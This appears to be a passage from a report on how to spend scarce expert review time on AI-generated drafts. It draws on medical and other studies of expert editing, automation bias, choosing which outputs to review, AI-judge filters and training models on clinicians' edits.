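An expert can also be right about the facts and still make the text worse. Strong abstracts lost some coherence when models revised them with a rubric. Experts' own edits may similarly reduce coherence once the model writes better answers than they do.

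OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, provides some evidence from medicine that expert feedback can make a good answer worse. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and a large set of marking criteria that OpenAI produced with 262 doctors. Doctors could improve answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models by editing them, but not answers from its April 2025 models, o3 and GPT-4.1. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the newer models outscored doctors on their own.

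The doctors changed the text themselves, so this tested direct editing, not comments to a model. Failing to improve an answer is also different from making it worse. GPT-4.1 marked all the answers, including its own, although its marks agreed with doctors' marks about as well as doctors agreed with one another. Doctors don't normally write long chat replies, so the format may have favoured the models.

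Later results point in the same direction but don't test editing. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* (2026) reports on a harder version of the test. GPT-5.4, running in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, scored 59.0, while answers that doctors wrote from scratch, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. A doctor who couldn't have written a better answer may still notice a dangerous dose in it, so the lower score doesn't show that doctors are poor critics.

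People with less expertise than these doctors can still improve a model's text if it has enough problems to fix. Zhao, Chen and Bai (2026), in *Monitoring AI-generated English research texts*, asked 73 students of agriculture, forestry and related subjects to mark problems in two English paragraphs, then choose one and revise it by hand. A chatbot, Doubao, had written both paragraphs from Chinese source material, which the students also had. The students were in their third or fourth year of university or the first year of a master's degree.

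Three experts rated the results on a seven-point scale. Average quality rose from 4.57 to 4.82, with 63 paragraphs improving and 10 getting worse. The experts knew which paragraphs were revisions, and this could have influenced such a small difference. An improvement is still plausible because the paragraphs were mediocre and the students could check them against the source.

Students who marked more problems in their chosen paragraph tended to produce better revisions, as did those who knew more about the subject. Students who trusted AI writing more tended to produce worse ones. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a reviser needs to find something specific to fix.

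Detailed prompts may have improved the paragraphs more than the students' revisions did. For each student, Doubao wrote two paragraphs, one from a general request and one from detailed instructions about terms, measurements and the limits of the evidence. The paragraphs written from detailed instructions were rated 0.61 points higher on average, more than twice the average gain from the students' revisions.

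### Calculating the net effect

A simple model shows when feedback does more good than harm. It uses three quantities:

- F is the share of drafts that are faulty.
- A is the expert's accuracy, meaning the share of drafts they judge correctly.
- C is compliance, the chance that the model carries out a comment.

Assume that the expert is equally accurate on faulty and sound drafts, that carrying out a correct comment fixes the draft, and that carrying out a mistaken one spoils it. The change in the share of correct answers is then:

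Net change = F × A × C − (1 − F) × (1 − A) × C

This simplifies to:

Net change = C × [A − (1 − F)]

Since 1 − F is the share of drafts that were already right, feedback helps only if the expert is right more often than the model. Greater compliance makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't change which of the two occurs.

That changes if the model can tell good comments from bad ones. The table uses invented numbers, with an expert who is 90% accurate and a model that carries out 80% of correct comments. The model also carries out 80% of mistaken comments in the middle column, but only 20% in the last.

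| Faulty drafts | Net change, equal compliance | Net change, model rejects most mistaken comments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +32 points | +35 points |
| 10% | 0 | +5.4 points |
| 2% | −6.4 points | −0.5 points |

The same expert's feedback greatly improves a weak model's answers but makes a very strong model's answers worse overall. When only 2% of drafts are faulty, feedback makes the answers slightly worse overall even if the model rejects four out of five mistaken comments.

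Real experts can do better than this because they don't have to comment on everything. If they speak up only when they are sure, they will miss more faults but make far fewer mistaken objections, which is better overall when most drafts are sound. The calculation also counts every error equally, although a doctor who catches one fatal dose does more good than several clumsy edits do harm.

The share of faulty drafts also helps explain why researchers seldom find harm in experiments on feedback. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of the performance of the large language models*, had specialists in blood cancer comment on answers by three OpenAI models. Average scores rose for all three. With the newest, o1, both answers that received feedback went from "insufficient" to "excellent". But the specialists commented only on answers they had already rated insufficient, so the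 study could not have shown feedback making a good answer worse.

### Telling the model to challenge a comment

The model doesn't have to follow every comment. It could be instructed to treat comments as possibly mistaken, check each one, and object when it disagrees. No published experiment seems to have tested such an instruction on experts' critiques, but there is some related evidence.

Ravikiran and Vohra also varied how reliable the source of a wrong answer was supposed to be. The table again shows how often models switched from a correct answer to the source's wrong one.

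| Model | Source right 20% of the time | Source right 50% of the time | Source right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |

A warning that the source was unreliable protected Claude and Gemma well against bad corrections. It made no difference to Qwen, and GPT-5.4 was fairly resistant even without it. The researchers didn't repeat the test with correct answers from these sources, so it is unclear how many good corrections the models would also have rejected.

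That drawback could be serious, because models already reject some correct feedback. *Position Matters More Than Channel* found that showing the model its own earlier answer made it more resistant to wrong advice but also blocked valid corrections. When a correct note gave no reasons, the share of wrong answers it fixed fell by 40 percentage points, even after allowing for changes the model would have made without advice.

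Giving reasons overcame much of this resistance. When the model could see its earlier answer, correct notes fixed 71.4% of wrong answers if they included reasons and 23.3% if they didn't. Reasons also made wrong notes more persuasive, so whether they help overall depends on how many drafts are faulty. Suppose again that an expert is 90% accurate and that these rates apply. If 10% of drafts are faulty, notes with reasons raise the share of correct answers by 4.6 points, and notes without reasons raise it by 1.9. If only 2% are faulty, notes with reasons lower the share by 0.7 points, while notes without reasons raise it by 0.2.

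Reporting a disagreement may be safer than having the model settle it alone. The physicists in *TheoPhysEval* found their mistakes because someone went back to them with an answer that didn't match. A model could respond to the Scottish solicitor's comment in the same way, by leaving "eighteenth" in place and asking whether the claim falls under English or Scottish law.

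## How should a small amount of expert time be spent?

An expert with little time should spend most of it reading the outputs most likely to need correction. Whether they comment on a fault or fix it by hand matters less. A comment saves time when the edit would be long, but in a short text, typing the correction may be faster.

### The case for a short critique

In lightweight oversight, an expert writes a short critique, the model makes the edit, and someone checks the result. The solicitor in the invented example needed only 16 words to correct a wrong deadline. Only the critique requires a solicitor. A colleague with no legal training could check the revision, because they would know from the critique what had to change.

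Asking experts to comment on a draft instead of editing it can fail in two ways. Reviewers may approve the draft without commenting because it looks finished. The model may also carry out a comment wrongly, so that the expert has to comment again or make the edit after all, which can take longer in total than editing from the start.

### Nine eye surgeons and 144 questions

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Three doctors answered each question, each in a different way. One wrote the answer from scratch. Another directly edited a draft by GPT-4o. The third could change the draft only by typing instructions to GPT-4o, which revised it and highlighted the changes.

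| | Writing | Direct editing | Instructing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 52.0 s | 27.9 s | 46.4 s |
| Average time when the doctor changed the draft | – | 50.2 s | 85.3 s |
| Drafts changed | – | 34 of 144 | 51 of 144 |
| Average length of final answer, in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Direct editing was the fastest method on average, mainly because the doctors left three-quarters of the drafts unchanged. Judging from the figures, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they accepted. When they did make changes, editing took about as long as writing a new answer, and instructing took much longer.

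The doctors nevertheless rated instructing as the least demanding method, mentally and physically, and writing as the most demanding. One explained that adding a sentence by hand meant matching the draft's grammar and finding a place for it, whereas GPT-4o did both. Three doctors did a session on their phones, where selecting and deleting text is awkward, and all three preferred instructing for that session. Some of the extra time may also be because the doctors were unfamiliar with the method.

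Instructing worked less well for large changes. The doctors gave 134 instructions for 51 answers, and two answers took seven each. One doctor complained that the drafts made several points, each needing its own corrections. Another said that when she disagreed with a long answer, she had to type out the whole replacement as an instruction, which removes the advantage of commenting.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) also reports a difference by length: physicians working with Dartmouth researchers say that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages, while longer drafts can contain errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found inconsistent time savings in live trials, although many clinicians felt that the drafts reduced their workload.

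GPT-4o failed to carry out at least five (about 4%) of the 134 instructions as intended. For example, it removed the second sentence of an answer when told to remove the third. The doctors could see the changes highlighted and undo them. Direct editing introduced grammatical mistakes, punctuation errors or overly informal phrasing into nine answers. GPT-4o's rewrites had none of these faults.

Doctors from the other groups rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them. Both methods that started from a draft scored higher than writing from scratch on accuracy, completeness and safety. Instructing scored slightly higher than direct editing, but the difference was statistically significant only for safety. The draft-based methods' advantage in completeness is unsurprising, since the answers doctors wrote from scratch were about a quarter as long. Nobody rated all the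 drafts before review, so the study can't show how much the doctors' changes improved them.

The doctors made 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and 9 changes to wording or structure. Many of these edits adapted generic answers to local practice. The doctors replaced the name of one surgical technique with that of a more common one, converted prices from dollars to rupees, and added advice to avoid dust and sunlight. They nearly always deleted closing lines that told patients to consult their doctor.

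One draft wrongly told patients that cataract surgery involves no needle in the eye. A doctor editing the text directly changed the sentence to explain that surgeons do use needles for some steps. A doctor instructing the model told it to remove the sentence, which took less effort but left patients without the correct information.

### When reviewers wave drafts through

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Some of the ophthalmologists noticed it in themselves. One would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left a draft's advice of one week unchanged because it was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors thought.

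The doctors changed 17 more drafts when they instructed the model than when they edited by hand, even though the questions were the same. Perhaps they let more small faults pass when fixing them by hand was tedious. If so, some of the extra time spent instructing went into extra corrections. With only nine doctors, though, the difference may reflect personal habits.

The amount of editing is a poor measure of how many errors a text contains. Reviewers who edit little may be careless, or they may be leaving good drafts alone, as the teachers who sent most AI feedback unedited may have done. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised summaries of 100 hospital admissions. On average they edited 31.5% of the AI-written summaries and 44.8% of the physician-written ones, which the researchers took as a sign that the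 AI summaries were better. But senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the AI-written drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with planted errors in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, but even they got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Real tools may make errors less often than this simulated one did, which could make their errors harder to catch.

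The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less watchful when a system rarely makes mistakes. Medical Economics (2026) reports that in a pilot of an AI note-taking tool at the University of California, Davis, 94.7% of notes were free of serious errors and physicians signed nearly 15% without edits. One error was an instruction to start taking aspirin that nobody had prescribed.

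Pointing reviewers to the doubtful cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Some physicians also received a general reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the advice. The uncertainty range is wide (1.4 to 13.9 points), and the trial can't show which cue worked because it tested them together.

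### Choosing what the expert sees

If an expert can review only 200 of 1,000 outputs, someone has to pick the 200. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) points out that when the number of reviews is fixed, only the ranking of the outputs matters. A score that gives every output at least a 90% chance of being right may be far too optimistic, but it is still useful for picking the 200 if the worst outputs get the lowest scores.

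Ranking outputs by the model's own uncertainty fails on those that most need an expert, which are wrong but look certain. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of financial questions, signals from the models' outputs caught only 7–25% of confident wrong answers when reviewers could check 20% of all answers. Picking at random would catch about 20%. Probes that read the models' internal states caught 26–40%, but many organisations use models whose internal states they can't access.

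*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for weighing not only the chance of an error but also whether a reviewer could fix it, how much harm it would do and how long the review would take. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests a score based on whether an expert's input would improve the decision. For example, if every plausible answer to a question leads to the same treatment, a doctor's opinion adds little, even when the model is very uncertain.

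Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, turned the choice into a formal problem. An "editor", who may be a human expert or a stronger model, either confirms an output or changes it. Reviewing an output z costs c(z), and η(z) is the chance that the editor would change it. The aim is to leave as few faulty outputs as possible among those the editor skips. Two limits apply: the total cost must stay within a budget, and no more than a share ε of the reviews may end in a confirmation. The best policy under these limits is to review an output when:

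η(z) > α + β × c(z)

Here α sets how selective the policy is overall, and β makes it more selective about outputs that take longer to review. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.05 per minute (invented figures). The policy then selects an output that takes two minutes to review only if it has at least a 40% chance of needing an edit. For an output that takes ten minutes, the threshold is 80%.

Nobody knows η in advance, so the researchers' algorithm, EDIT, estimates it as reviews come in:

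1. A batch of outputs arrives, and the software estimates the chance that each needs an edit.
2. It selects the outputs above the threshold, raising β just enough to stay within the batch's budget.
3. The editor confirms or corrects the selected outputs.
4. If the editor confirmed more than the share ε, the software raises α for the next batch. If the editor confirmed less, it lowers α.
5. The software uses the editor's decisions to improve its estimates.

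The algorithm always stays within the budget and guarantees that the average share of confirmations exceeds ε by at most a small margin. That margin was 4.4 percentage points in the main experiments and shrinks as batches accumulate. There is no such guarantee for missed faults, because nobody checks the outputs the algorithm skips.

Mirrokni and colleagues tested EDIT on answers by Llama 3.3 70B to questions from four benchmarks. The editor could review up to five answers in each of 250 batches of ten. No person edited the answers. An answer counted as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark, a rule that matched a human annotator's judgement on 96.5% of 200 examples. For comparison, Llama itself read each batch and picked the answers to review. This table gives the shares of answers reviewed, as implied by the paper's figures.

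| Benchmark | EDIT: answers reviewed | EDIT: faulty answers found | Llama's picks: answers reviewed | Llama's picks: faulty answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 44% | 78% | 38% | 62% |
| MMLU-Pro | 50% | 70% | 24% | 24% |
| GPQA | 50% | 64% | 31% | 31% |
| PopQA | 31% | 41% | 17% | 22% |

Random selection finds faults in proportion to the number of answers reviewed. Llama's picks did no better than random selection on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. EDIT beat random selection on all four tests, by 10 to 34 points. It uses a small language model to represent each answer and a simple classifier trained on the editor's decisions.

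The results probably overstate how well EDIT works. The researchers drew the 2,500 answers with replacement from a fixed pool, and MATH-500 has only 500 problems, so each problem came up about five times on average. The classifier may partly have learned to recognise answers that the editor had already corrected, which would seldom be possible with new questions. A budget of half the answers is also more than a busy expert could usually manage.

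Limiting confirmations might also give reviewers more reason to stay alert, because a larger share of the outputs in their queue would be faulty. The experiments didn't measure this effect.

### Accept, revise or reject

A simpler filter sorts outputs by a score from an AI judge. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic*, used one to build a collection of mental-health advice in Bangla. Three models wrote the advice, and Grok 4 scored it from 1 to 5 on empathy, cultural fit, clarity and safety. The average determined what happened next:

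- At 4 or above, the pipeline accepted the answer.
- From 2.5 up to 4, trained annotators revised it under the supervision of psychologists, and Grok scored it again.
- Below 2.5, the model had to write a new answer.

The pipeline sent between 29% and 33% of answers for revision, depending on the model. Grok then accepted 90–95% of the revised answers, but its acceptance is weaker evidence than approval by an independent psychologist.

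If the judge can't detect a fault, it gives the faulty answer a high score and the answer is accepted. If the answer reaches an annotator for another reason, the judge still can't tell whether the revision has removed the fault. The AI judges that preferred polished revisions to corrected ones missed faults in this way. Grok's judgments also matched psychologists' least where mistakes could do most harm. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.71 overall but 0.57 for self-destructive thoughts and 0.59 for sexual abuse.

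Because the scores are averaged, an answer can pass even when the judge has noticed a fault. An answer that scores 5 for empathy, cultural fit and clarity but 1 for safety averages 4, so it passes. The scoring guide reserves a safety score of 1 for advice that is clearly unethical or unsafe. Requiring a minimum score on each criterion would prevent this. Sending every answer about self-harm to a psychologist would avoid relying on the judge where it is weakest.

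Faria and colleagues also had two psychologists review the accepted answers. This makes the collection safer, but it gives up much of the time the filter was supposed to save. The psychologists could spend less time by reviewing all the high-risk answers and a random sample of the rest.

### Reusing past corrections

An expert's correction is worth more if it prevents the same fault in later drafts. The simplest way to reuse a correction is to add it to the prompt. The ophthalmologists shouldn't have to convert dollars to rupees more than once. Sharma and colleagues recommend telling the model about the hospital's location and practices before it writes. They also suggest two-sentence answers by default, which would have spared the doctors many of their deletions.

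Examples of experts' work can help too. When Faria and colleagues added psychologists' answers to the prompt, Grok's average rating of GPT-4o mini's empathy rose from 3.0 to 3.5. Instructions to play an adviser and reflect before answering raised it to 3.9.

Training a model on experts' edits is riskier, because experts often add information the model couldn't have known. A doctor may correct a note using a test result that arrived after the model wrote its draft. A model trained on that correction can learn to include test results even when it hasn't seen any.

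In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes from 30,000 patient encounters to estimate how common such additions are. More than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition or change that the model's input did not support. These edits weren't necessarily wrong, since the clinician may have spoken to the patient or seen a newer record.

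To test the effect on training, the researchers had three small models draft summaries of 5,821 hospital admissions from a public dataset. GPT-5.5 then edited the drafts to match the content and style of clinicians' summaries of the same admissions. Nurse practitioners reviewed a sample of 25 edits and judged all of them reasonable.

After all three models were trained on the unfiltered edits, their summaries resembled the clinicians' more closely. One measure of shared medical terms rose from 0.229 to 0.359 for Gemma 3 4B. But the summaries became less faithful to the patients' records. On a five-point accuracy scale, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 3.39 to 1.94 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2.92 to 1.95.

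The researchers then had GPT-5.5 find the edits that the records did not support, and reversed them before training. The models kept much of the improvement and lost little or no accuracy. In a separate check, nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten admissions with those from the untrained models:

- After training on unfiltered edits, the summaries were less faithful to the records in 80% of cases.
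- After training on supported edits only, they were at least as faithful in 90%.
- After the researchers also removed edits that reflected personal preference, they were at least as faithful in 60%.

Ten admissions are too few to rank the two filters, but the damage from unfiltered edits also appeared in the automatic scores. Personal preferences were hard to tell from general improvements. GPT-5.5's judgments matched the experts' on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts often disagreed with one another. For example, someone should check whether the ophthalmologist's colleagues agree with his two-week rule for washing hair before adding it to the prompt for the whole hospital.

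### Predicting what the expert will ask for

Software might also save time by suggesting corrections that the expert could approve with a click. In *Edit Recommendation*, Kikuta (2026) tested whether models can predict the next change a user will request. Each model made five guesses for each of 1,136 real ChatGPT conversations. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, guessed the actual request in 47% of conversations, and the weakest in 10%. A fixed list of five popular requests included it in 17%.

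GPT-6.1 Sol predicted 57% of user requests that followed from the conversation, such as shortening a text or fixing an error, but only 18% of those that introduced new information. Most of these users were probably not acting as experts, but the result suggests that a model's suggestions can give experts only limited help, because experts' most valuable comments often contain facts the model doesn't have.

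Frequent wrong suggestions would also waste the expert's attention. Kikuta trained a second model to decide when to show a suggestion. At one setting, the success rate of GPT-6.1 Sol's suggestions rose from 47% to 62%, but users would see suggestions only 28% of the time and miss 63% of the correct ones. Experts who see several plausible corrections may also stop looking for others, a form of automation bias.

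### What reviewing 1,000 outputs might cost

In this invented example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and a filter flags 200 outputs, including 60 of the faulty ones. The expert spends two minutes reading each flagged output and identifies 48 of the 60 faulty ones.

A direct edit takes four minutes and always works. A critique takes one minute, and checking the revision takes another. The model carries out 43 of the 48 critiques correctly. The expert catches four of the five failures during the check and fixes those by hand.

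| | Critique and revision | Direct editing |
|---|---|---|
| Reading flagged outputs | 400 min | 400 min |
| Writing critiques or editing | 48 min | 192 min |
| Checking revisions | 48 min | – |
| Fixing failed revisions by hand | 16 min | – |
| Total | 512 min | 592 min |
| Faults fixed | 47 | 48 |
| Faults missed | 53 | 52 |

Critiques save 80 minutes, about 14% of the total, but leave one more fault uncorrected. The saving is small because reading takes 400 minutes either way. Of the 53 faults that remain, 40 are in outputs the expert never saw, 12 are faults the expert missed in outputs they read, and only one comes from a failed revision.

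Improving the filter would help more. If its 200 flagged outputs included 75 of the faulty ones, an expert who noticed faults at the same rate would find 60. That is 12 more faults for about 28 extra minutes. If the expert used the 80 minutes saved to check 40 more outputs, chosen at random from those the filter passed, they would find about two more faults.

Whether critiques save time at all depends on how long the edits take. Let e be the time for a direct edit, w the time to write a critique, k the time to check the revision, and f the share of revisions that the expert ends up fixing by hand. A critique is quicker when:

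e > (w + k) / (1 − f)

With the figures above, the break-even point is about 2.2 minutes. The ophthalmologists' direct edits took only 50 seconds, including reading the draft, which helps explain why instructing the model was slower for them. A lawyer restructuring a ten-page letter would take much longer than 2.2 minutes.

The example assumes that the expert never criticises a sound output. If they criticised 5% of the 140 sound outputs in the flagged pile, the model could spoil up to seven of them. That would outweigh the difference in missed faults between the two methods.

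### A procedure

1. Select the outputs to review. Rank them by the chance that the expert would change them, the harm an error would do and the time a review would take. Send the most dangerous subjects to the expert whatever their score.
2. Have the expert write a critique that locates the fault, gives the correction and identifies anything that must stay. If the correction takes only a moment, the expert should make it by hand, or use in-place feedback where the software allows it.
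3. Have the model revise the draft, with permission to question a comment that seems mistaken instead of carrying it out.
4. Compare the changes with the critique. Software can highlight every difference and flag new numbers or missing hedges, and a reviewer can undo whatever nobody requested. Jha and colleagues think that preventing such drift completely will require controls in the surrounding software as well as instructions in the prompt.
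5. Check that the fault has gone. A nurse or paralegal can often do this with the critique in hand and return doubtful cases to the expert.
6. Sample the unflagged outputs at random and have the expert read them as carefully as the flagged ones. The developers of *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* had physicians evaluate 356 of the 7,545 notes in the Davis pilot. Smaller samples can mislead. If an expert reads 50 of the 800 unflagged outputs and finds nothing wrong, up to about 6% of them could still be faulty, or 48 outputs. Any faults that do turn up show what the filter is missing, so they should go into its training data.
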